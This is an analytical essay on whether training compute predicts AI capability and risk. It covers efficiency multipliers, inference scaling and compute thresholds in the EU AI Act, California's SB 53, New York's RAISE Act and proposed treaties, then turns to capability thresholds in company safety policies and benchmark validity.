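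Models trained to reason at length also spend more compute on each answer. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. The figures don't separate the effect of the extra training from that of the longer answers.

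AlphaGo Zero, which chose its moves in Go with a neural network and a search that looked ahead, is a cleaner example. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a stark gap in strength between the network alone and the network with search. The program also played better when it had more time per move, with no change in its training compute. A language model can likewise use more compute to answer a question, by writing a longer chain of reasoning or by making many attempts and choosing among them. Its accuracy often rises by roughly the same amount each time that compute is multiplied by ten. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that developers can also get more from a modest model by giving it tools and memory, and calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". This is a fair criticism of the word "determines", but training compute can still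 correlate with capability when other factors also affect it, though the correlation weakens as their influence grows.

### The falling cost of a given score

All these changes affect what users pay. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

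This is the cost of running models, so it doesn't directly measure how much training compute a given ability needs. Some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware. Roodman and Bye say that the cost of a score falls six times as fast as the price of computing. If that compares exponential rates, computing becomes about 1.5 times cheaper each year, and other causes account for the remaining factor of 8.5. Better algorithms and smaller models must account for much of that factor, but competition may too. The cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability. A reader, Nils H. Lehr, objected that AI companies run at a loss, so investors may be covering part of the cost.

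The price data show how quickly models become able to do more with the same amount of computing when they answer. They don't show that every ability becomes 13 times easier to train each year, though the figure could easily be misused to claim this.

### Effective compute as a borrowed ratio

Effective compute is an attempt to improve the prediction by counting better algorithms as if they were extra arithmetic:

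effective compute = training compute × efficiency multiplier

To calculate the multiplier, researchers estimate how much compute a reference algorithm would need to match a model trained with a newer algorithm, then divide by the compute the newer model used. If the newer model used 10^24 FLOP and the reference algorithm would have needed 10^25, the multiplier is 10 and the newer model's effective compute is 10^25 FLOP.

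Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from hundreds of past language models, that the multiplier grew by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or 2.5-fold a year. Applying the multiplier to any model assumes that it holds at other scales and on other tasks. AI Impacts similarly relied on a ratio measured elsewhere when it converted the brain's TEPS into FLOP/s.

Gundlach and colleagues investigated the question of scale by training small models, the largest of which had 29 million parameters. They removed improvements such as newer activation functions, normalisation and optimisers, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. Published estimates for other improvements added less than another factor of ten. At small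 scales, the group could therefore account for less than a 100-fold gain, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

Much of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which began replacing an older kind of network called the LSTM in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest target loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the trend to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. No single multiplier describes the Transformer's advantage, because its loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows.

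Forethought calculates the error from misapplying the multiplier, using figures from an earlier version of the same study. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 with compute growing as it did historically, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Applying the larger figure to a 10^18 FLOP model would overstate its effective compute by a factor of about 140.

The efficiency multiplier also depends on the reference algorithm, and different references can give different correct values. A developer might use the same Transformer recipe every year and quadruple the compute each time. Its multiplier relative to an LSTM would rise every year, even though its algorithm hadn't changed, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale. If the reference were the first year's Transformer, the multiplier would stay at 1.

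Multiplying the gains from separate improvements does not give their combined gain. Multiplying the individual results of Gundlach and colleagues predicts that a modern Transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as their LSTM, but they found it was 7.9 times as efficient.

Their totals for large models also need some caution. Measured in logarithms, they attribute 88 percent of the gains they can account for up to 2023 to the Transformer and the switch from Kaplan's scaling advice to Chinchilla's. They reached that figure by extending trends from tiny models to training runs many orders of magnitude larger. They also treated mixture of experts, a popular design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other studies that found gains of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20, each growing with compute. The gain from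 filtering training data may instead shrink as compute grows. Forethought describes one study which found that filtering helps at small scales and does harm at large enough ones.

Over short periods the error is much smaller. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the multiplier is 3.3. To test the new algorithms without extra compute, the company could train a smaller version of the 2026 model with 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that version, the multiplier is 2.5. Davidson considers this kind of difference modest, and it is for one year, but it would compound to a factor of ten if it were repeated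 every year for eight years.

Applying one task's multiplier to another task is even riskier. Nearly all the careful work on efficiency measures loss, and Forethought knows of no comparable function relating compute to performance on whole tasks. The cost of answering questions gives some indication of how much tasks differ. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates by Erol and colleagues for two sets of mathematics problems, MATH 500 and AIME 2024. The table gives these and the earlier results as yearly rates. The image-recognition row comes from a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown that Gundlach and colleagues cite. The study found that the compute needed to match the AlexNet network fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

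| What fell | Fall per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute for AlexNet's image-recognition performance, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Training compute for a given language-model loss, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | 2.5-fold |
| The same, 2017–2025, with compute growing (Forethought) | 3.5-fold |
| The same, 2017–2025, with compute held at 10^18 FLOP (Forethought) | 1.9-fold |
| Cost of a given score on game-based puzzles (Roodman and Bye) | 7- to 10-fold |
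| Cost of a given score in mathematics (Roodman and Bye) | 16- to 19-fold |
| Cost of solving AIME 2024 problems (Erol and colleagues) | 3.2-fold |
| Cost of solving MATH 500 problems (Erol and colleagues) | 24.5-fold |

The last two rows both concern mathematics, and they differ by a factor of almost eight. Effective compute is a reasonable way to compare a company's new model with its previous one when the two are similar in scale and measured by the same loss. An estimate that covers a decade, or that extends from predicting text to solving problems, could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

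### Adding the compute spent on answers

Another repair is to put training compute and inference compute, the amount spent on producing an answer, into one formula by adding their logarithms:

log-odds of success = α + β × log(training compute) + γ × log(inference compute)

There is a good argument for the form of Owen's formula in at least one case. Suppose a model solves a problem on one attempt in 1,000, and a program can recognise the right answer. Ten independent attempts raise the chance of success to about 1 in 100, and 100 raise it to about 1 in 10. Each tenfold increase in inference compute adds about the same amount to the log-odds, just as each tenfold increase in training compute does in the formula.

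The coefficients β and γ then determine how much inference compute can substitute for training compute. Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 when it can sample repeatedly or reason for longer. If β and γ were equal, making up for the missing training would take 100 times as much inference compute. If γ were half of β, it would take 10,000 times as much, which might be affordable for one important question but far too expensive for a chat service.

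The exchange rate between training and inference compute probably varies. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that an earlier formula, which adjusts a scaling law for inference in log-odds, had no fitted numbers and might not carry over from one way of using inference compute to another. Repeated attempts help most when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and software. Without a checker, a model can choose its most common answer, but this makes results worse if that answer is wrong. Models can't solve some problems however often they try, and more attempts would probably have helped GPT-5 little on the METR tasks it failed every time.

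Counting inference compute in FLOP has the same problem as describing a machine by its FLOP/s, because both measures leave out memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent estimate uses an index that also includes memory and communication, so FLOP alone would have missed much of the growth.

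A developer knows a model's training compute when training ends, but its inference compute depends on how many copies each user runs and for how long. One user may use a thousand times as much inference compute as another on the same model.

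## Training-compute thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to an AI model. Lawmakers favour training compute over inference compute because they want to know which models a rule covers before the public starts using them. Ansari points out in *Beyond Training* that the European and US thresholds attach no duties to inference compute.

### The thresholds and their status

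| Rule | Threshold | What follows above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | A presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Published safety information and incident reports, with further duties for large companies | Took effect in January 2026 |
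| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, as first passed | Safety plans and incident reports | Signed in December 2025, with amendments agreed |

The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the potential to cause harm on a large scale. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, an official text with amendments up to 27 July 2026, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities". To keep up with the state of the art, the Commission can amend this figure without a new law.

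Heim and Koessler explain the presumption in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). The company responsible for a model, called its provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass the threshold. The provider may then try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. For models below the threshold, the Commission can consider other criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the number of users and wide reach in the EU market. The law presumes wide reach when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

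Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

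The US order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, needed only the more modest inference that models trained with more than 10^26 operations were worth knowing about. Developers had to report these models to the government, describe how they protected them and share the results of safety tests.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, takes more than 10^26 operations. Duties follow directly from this definition, with no presumption about capability, so a developer can't avoid them by showing that the model is harmless. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

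New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. This partly dealt with the problem that a distilled model's official compute total is misleadingly low. The governor signed the act after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

### The EU rule as a chain of inferences

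Written out in the way Kane recommends, the argument for the EU rule has four inferences:

1. The provider's figure is close to the FLOP that actually went into training the model.
2. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which is how the Act defines high-impact capabilities.
3. A model with such capabilities poses a systemic risk.
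4. The provider of a model that poses a systemic risk should evaluate it, reduce the risk, report incidents and guard the model.

Because providers can contest a classification, the inference from FLOP to capability needs to hold only for most models. The first and last inferences don't allow for such exceptions. The rule treats similar models differently if providers count FLOP in different ways, and even a correct classification leads to a bad decision if the duties are out of proportion to the risk.

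### Counting and reporting the FLOP

The European Commission's guidelines (2025) give two methods of estimating training compute. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, which performs at most 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week with 16-bit numbers. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would reach the EU threshold in a little over five weeks. If they averaged 40 percent of their top speed, they would need 13 weeks.

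The architecture-based method calculates the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of training text. For an ordinary language model, the formula is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10 percent below the threshold. But this figure covers only pre-training, the main training run. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, though Heim and Koessler knew of one large model for which it took up to 14 percent. An extra 14 percent would bring the model in this example to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold.

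Experts disagree about which computation should count towards a threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because scaling laws describe the effects of pre-training compute and partly because developers fine-tune the same model many times. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, would by default count all computation that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. The Commission's guidelines are similarly broad. They include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

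The broad count covers more of what makes a recent model capable, but it weakens the evidence for the next inference. Researchers established the link between compute and loss by varying pre-training, and nobody has shown that a FLOP used to generate synthetic data has the same effect. Article 51 also does not distinguish 8-bit from 32-bit operations.

Heim and Koessler reply that exact counting rules are not critical, because the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 50 percent error amounts to three or four months of growth. This is a good answer for the field as a whole, but less reassuring for a company whose model falls just above or below the threshold.

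Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model may itself become a provider. The guidelines suggest that it should if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. But Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can improve a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A modification could therefore change a model's abilities greatly while using far less than a third of the original compute.

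Providers must give the Commission their own compute estimates and explain how they calculated them, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had established an independent technical way to check such figures or detect training runs that a company had left out. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, November 2026) summarised an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute.

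Self-reporting has failed in a similar case. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) mentions an earlier New York AI rule that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and few of them complied. Some developers may also deliberately keep a model's official compute total below a threshold, although Heim and Koessler argue that this generally means accepting a weaker model.

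Erben and colleagues recommend that providers submit estimates by both methods so that a regulator can look for discrepancies. They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This might expose false reports, but it assumes the close link between compute and performance that the threshold depends on. A developer with an unusually efficient training method would look just like one that had under-reported its compute.

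### From FLOP to high-impact capabilities

The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but its compute threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues think legislators probably chose this number to cover the leading models at the time of drafting. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4, one of those models, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. According to Heim and Koessler, only one model available in the EU in July 2024 had an official figure above the threshold, though a few more had probably passed it.

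Suppose that a threshold of 10^25 was right in 2023. If the training compute of leading models then grew fourfold a year, the threshold would have had to rise to 6.4 × 10^26 by 2026 to keep the same position relative to them. But legislators might instead have wanted to catch every model as capable as those of 2023. If algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the threshold would have had to fall to 6.4 × 10^23 by 2026. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, and the current figure lies between them.

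Heim and Koessler read the Act as aimed at the leading models of the day, which is the natural reading of its definition. If they are right, the presumption is now wrong about many of the models it covers. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it hadn't committed to doing so. The official text still had 10^25 in late July.

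The other aim makes more sense for some dangers. A model that can help an amateur make a weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a better model. But it may become less dangerous as people learn to defend against it, which Erben and colleagues list as a reason to raise a threshold over time. They also ask officials to decide which aim to pursue, because more data on compute can't settle that question.

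Article 51 of the EU AI Act adds to the confusion by naming "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to change the threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper or faster chips let more companies afford a given amount of training compute, but don't change what a model can do with it. This may be a reason to raise the threshold to limit the burden on companies and regulators, but it doesn't affect whether capability can be inferred from FLOP.

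Researchers could test this inference by classifying models without using FLOP. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which experts prepared for the Commission, proposes combining scores on varied benchmarks into a few capability measures and using these to identify the most advanced models. A regulator could then count how often the threshold and the benchmarks classify a model the same way. Kearns's work suggests that a factor extracted from benchmark scores may partly reflect model size, which would make agreement with training compute weaker evidence for the inference.

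The Act provides a remedy for each kind of error, but the remedies are unlikely to work equally well. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) confirms that a provider can contest the classification with evidence about the model's capabilities, and a provider with a harmless model has a strong incentive to do so. Nobody has the same incentive to report a dangerous model below the threshold, so the Commission or its scientific panel has to find it.

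### From capabilities to risk and duties

Under the Act, a model with high-impact capabilities poses a systemic risk by definition, whether or not it is dangerous to society. Heim and Koessler write that training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities and capabilities with risk, and conclude that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Even this cautious conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. If each of the three correlations in the chain between compute and risk were 0.8 and the errors were independent, compute and risk would correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. If the errors are not independent, the correlation can be even lower. For example, when one quantity correlates 0.7 with a second, and the second correlates 0.7 with a third, the first and third may be uncorrelated. To find out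 how strongly compute and risk are related, researchers would have to compare compute directly with harm, or with good estimates of harm.

Risk also depends on factors largely unrelated to a model's training. Heim and Koessler mention how many people want to misuse AI and can, whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society copes with failures. A moderately capable model that runs in thousands of hospitals and banks might cause more harm by failing than a stronger one with a few hundred users. For this reason, it makes sense that the Commission has the power to consider a model's reach.

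The relation between compute and risk may also differ between kinds of model. The US order therefore set a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, which one such model had probably passed by July 2024. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this lower threshold was sound. Specialised tools, such as those that predict protein shapes, need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a low threshold could cover a great many laboratories. Data quality also matters more for these tools, and researchers have much less evidence that scaling laws apply to them.

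How much this weakness matters depends on what the law requires of providers. Heim and Koessler argue that a cruder proxy should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. Notifying the Commission takes little effort, and evaluating a model makes sense when no one knows how dangerous it is. The duty to reduce risks is harder to justify with a FLOP count. Heim and Koessler defend it by interpreting the Act to mean that evaluation results determine which precautions a provider must take. If regulators apply the duty that way, they use the FLOP count only to determine which providers must look for risks.

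### The case for a crude filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these weaknesses but argue that regulators need a starting point and that the alternatives are all worse.

The best argument for compute thresholds is that they can be applied before a model is trained. Belfield notes that people often learn what a model can do only after its training, or even after its release, when it may already have caused harm or been stolen. Evaluations can't help a regulator who needs to know about a model before it exists. Developers, however, know roughly how much compute they will use, because they have to reserve and pay for it. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer is usually certain of passing the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins. They recommend an early notification at the planning stage, a fuller one when training ends and another when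 the model is ready.

Compute is also easier to measure than the alternatives, such as whether a model can plan a cyberattack, which evaluators can disagree about. Engineers with the same records should arrive at similar FLOP counts, and cloud companies could confirm how much computing a customer had bought without seeing the customer's data or code.

Compute thresholds also exempt small developers. Heim and Koessler calculated in 2024 that 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in rented chips and 10^26 about $70 million. A company that can spend this much can afford to test its model, while most university groups and start-ups never come near the threshold. This advantage shrinks over time, because the computing power a dollar buys for machine learning doubles about every two years.

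Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) add in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of. A compute threshold covers large models whatever their dangers turn out to be. This is an advantage over a checklist of known dangers only if unforeseen dangers come mostly from models trained with a lot of compute.

Laws often use crude numbers in this way. Bommasani and colleagues mention that US banks with at least $250 billion in assets receive closer supervision, and Heim and Koessler cite the EU's special rules for online platforms with 45 million monthly users. Supervisors use the asset threshold to decide which banks to examine closely, since crossing it doesn't in itself make a bank dangerous.

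This case is convincing for notification and testing. It relies on the predictive validity of training compute, which only has to predict better than the other information a regulator has at the same stage. It does not support rules that ban a model or declare it safe based on its FLOP count.

### What the critics say

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, has argued that compute thresholds are shortsighted. As Ansari summarises her argument in *Beyond Training*, the relationship between training compute and risk isn't stable, and more compute doesn't always mean more risk. Much also depends on how people use a model after training. Ansari accepts thresholds as a way to pick out models for attention but thinks they are inadequate as a system of regulation.

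The California report is the most influential statement of this middle position. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for it in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute "should not be used alone" and may work best as a cheap initial filter. Their reasons are that different types of model need very different amounts of compute, better algorithms quickly make any fixed figure outdated, and compute doesn't reflect how widely people use a model. Developers are also moving compute from training to inference, while distillation and synthetic data make training compute harder to count.

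Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to choose a quantity that fits the purpose of the law. Evaluation results suit a law against misuse, and the number of users suits a law against widespread disruption. Revenue or the number of employees may suit a law meant to protect start-ups. Each has practical drawbacks. For example, experts don't yet agree on which evaluations to trust, and the developer of an openly published model may not know how many people use it.

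California's legislature then passed SB 53, which partly follows this advice by basing its heaviest duties on revenue as well as compute. But Bommasani and colleagues had warned against general measures of company size, because small companies such as DeepSeek can build very influential models. Under SB 53, a company with a powerful model and $400 million in revenue is exempt from the heaviest duties. The revenue condition is a reasonable way to protect small businesses, but it doesn't help the law identify dangerous models more accurately.

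Heim and Koessler also want compute to serve only as an initial filter, so the two sides agree more than the tone of the debate suggests. They still disagree about how quickly the filter is getting worse and how much it misses.

### A screening example

The usual way to judge a filter is to count its errors. In an invented example, 20 of 200 released models are hazardous. A compute threshold flags 16 of the hazardous models and 24 of the others. Its sensitivity, the share of hazardous models it catches, is 80 percent. Of the 40 models it flags, 40 percent are hazardous.

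If the regulator examined 40 models at random, it would find about four hazardous ones. If it examined the 40 models flagged by the threshold instead, it would find 16, and only 2.5 percent of the unflagged models would be hazardous. The threshold is therefore very useful for deciding which models to examine, but it would be a terrible way to decide which to ban, because 60 percent of the banned models would be harmless.

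Now suppose more efficient algorithms let developers build many hazardous models with less compute. Of the 200 models, 20 are still hazardous, but the same threshold flags only 8 of them, along with 24 harmless ones. The regulator could restore the old sensitivity by lowering the threshold, but that would flag many more harmless models. The last row shows one possible result.

| Invented case | Hazardous models flagged | Other models flagged | Sensitivity | Share of flags correct | Hazardous models missed |
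|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 16 | 24 | 80% | 40% | 4 |
| Same threshold after efficiency gains | 8 | 24 | 40% | 25% | 12 |
| Lower threshold after efficiency gains | 16 | 64 | 80% | 20% | 4 |

In the second case, the threshold still does better than chance, since examining 32 models at random would find about three hazardous ones. Compute therefore predicts hazard, even though the threshold misses most of the hazardous models.

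Evaluators who carefully examine the 32 flagged models can clear the 24 harmless ones, but they never see the 12 hazardous models that the threshold missed. An initial filter should therefore err towards flagging too many models, up to the number the regulator's staff can examine. In the last row, they would have to examine 80 models instead of 32.

A regulator could also miss the decline. If it evaluated only flagged models, it would see the share of correct flags fall from 40 to 25 percent and might conclude that models in general were becoming safer. To measure the sensitivity, it would also have to evaluate some models below the threshold. A small sample wouldn't be enough, because 20 models chosen at random from the 168 below it would include only one or two hazardous ones on average. Getting real figures would also require an agreed way of deciding which models are hazardous, which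 is harder than counting FLOP.

### How people chose the numbers

Those who set compute thresholds have mostly chosen numbers by looking at how much training compute existing models had used. This is like an examiner setting a pass mark so that the best 20 candidates pass, rather than deciding what a competent candidate should know.

Heim and Koessler distinguish compute thresholds set above, at and below the frontier, which is the level of the largest training runs so far. The US threshold of 10^26 operations was above the frontier, since no developer had officially reported a model trained with that much compute by July 2024. A threshold above the frontier suits a government that wants early warning of models with unfamiliar abilities. The EU threshold was at the frontier, where models might already show signs of danger. A threshold below the frontier would give a margin of safety, but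 it would cover many models that later prove harmless.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that a threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They suggest reviewing it twice a year or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that size. This is a sensible way to match the regulator's workload to its staff. But a model could then leave the regulated group because a competitor had trained a bigger one, even though the model itself had not changed.

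This reasoning doesn't show that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The thresholds are all powers of ten, which suggests that nobody calculated them from evidence of harm. That may be acceptable for a filter. A regulator can legitimately set a threshold based on how many models it can examine, provided that nobody mistakes the threshold for the point where danger begins.

Some proposed treaties would go much further and prohibit training above a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in four of them, by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre.

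| Proposal | Training prohibited above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Computing speed prohibited above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

The strictest proposal would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, while the two loosest would set the limit 1,000 times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. Those two also allow different computing speeds. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years at the 10^19 FLOP/s allowed by one, and about four months at the 10^20 FLOP/s allowed by the other.

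A ban on training above a compute limit depends on a stronger assumption than the EU's presumption does. The EU rule works tolerably well if models above the threshold tend to be more capable. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous AI by limiting training compute works only if nobody can build a dangerous model below the limit. A single such model would disprove that assumption, and better algorithms make one more likely every year. The limit would therefore have to keep falling, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that secret computing facilities become harder to detect as the amount of hardware needed for a violation shrinks.

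Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, but they don't derive it from evidence about danger. They propose that experts give new models a broad set of capability tests and adjust the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. The limit would also include a substantial safety margin, because such tests are imprecise.

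This method would at least tie the number to something researchers can observe. It also makes the compute limit depend on capability tests, which Al Ramiah and colleagues reject as the main trigger for a pause because the tests can't reveal unknown dangers. They answer that broad tests can track general progress without identifying each danger. That is reasonable if danger rises with general ability, but the experts would still have to decide how much ability is too much, which they can't determine from a FLOP count.

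## Testing capability directly in company safety policies

If regulators need capability tests to set a compute limit, they could also base rules directly on the test results. Some AI companies already do this in their voluntary safety policies. They describe a capability threshold, a level of ability that requires stronger protections, and then look for evidence that a model has reached it.

### Thresholds for automated research

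The July 2026 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has four such thresholds. One covers AI systems that can do all the work of a large, first-rate research team, or speed it up dramatically, in fields where rapid advances could threaten international security. For now, the company assesses only AI research. It will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI capabilities improve twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect and twice as fast as in any sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. In the second case, automation must also be a plausible reason for much of the change, and further acceleration must look likely.

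No single test could establish either case. The first requires evidence about whole jobs, and the second requires evidence about a trend and its cause.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written similar thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its "High" level for AI self-improvement at a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. One sign of the next level, "Critical", is that a generation's improvement in models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework had a level for models that had been used to make AI development substantially faster than in the past. The company runs early-warning tests with alert levels that a model is meant to reach before the threshold itself. All these thresholds require comparing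 research with how it would have gone without the model, which nobody can observe once everyone is using it.

Evaluators can test the thresholds for weapons more directly. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it could stand in for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used automated questions, experts who probed the model for dangerous help, and uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold still takes judgement. Anthropic concluded that a later model, Mythos 5, did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

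### What happened to the compute triggers

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) to schedule tests and set a safety buffer. The company had to repeat its tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements. The buffer had to be large enough that a model with six times the effective compute of the tested model would still be below the threshold. It was larger than the fourfold gap between tests to give the company time to react.

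The buffer proved unworkable within a year. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict the effect of a sixfold increase with its techniques. Such predictions are difficult because a test score can stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of compute and then climb quickly. In October 2024 the company replaced the buffer with informal forecasts. It kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent testing had left its staff too little time to improve the tests.

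Other companies chose different multiples. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, and Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. The three companies would probably have chosen more similar figures if anyone had known how much extra compute it takes for a dangerous ability to appear.

Anthropic's current policy has no compute trigger. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The company's judgement about capability therefore helps determine when it must assess capability. Inexpensive tests may be good enough for that first judgement, but relying on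 it leaves the company more discretion than a FLOP count would.

Compute still appears in a footnote that explains what it means for progress to double in speed. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". At double the speed, two years of progress happen in one, and effective compute grows by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. If compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. This example uses effective compute to measure progress, which requires a more reliable metric than deciding when to run a test does. The efficiency multiplier varies too much between tasks and scales to measure progress well, and Anthropic sensibly bases the threshold itself on overall capabilities.

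### How well benchmarks measure what they name

Replacing compute with direct tests is an improvement only if the tests measure the abilities they are named after. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks to see how well their creators dealt with this problem. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. After comparing GPT-4o mini's decisions with human ones on a sample of 50, they used it to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose the final 445 and answered questions about each, covering the ability it was supposed to measure, the tasks, the scoring and its creators' claims.

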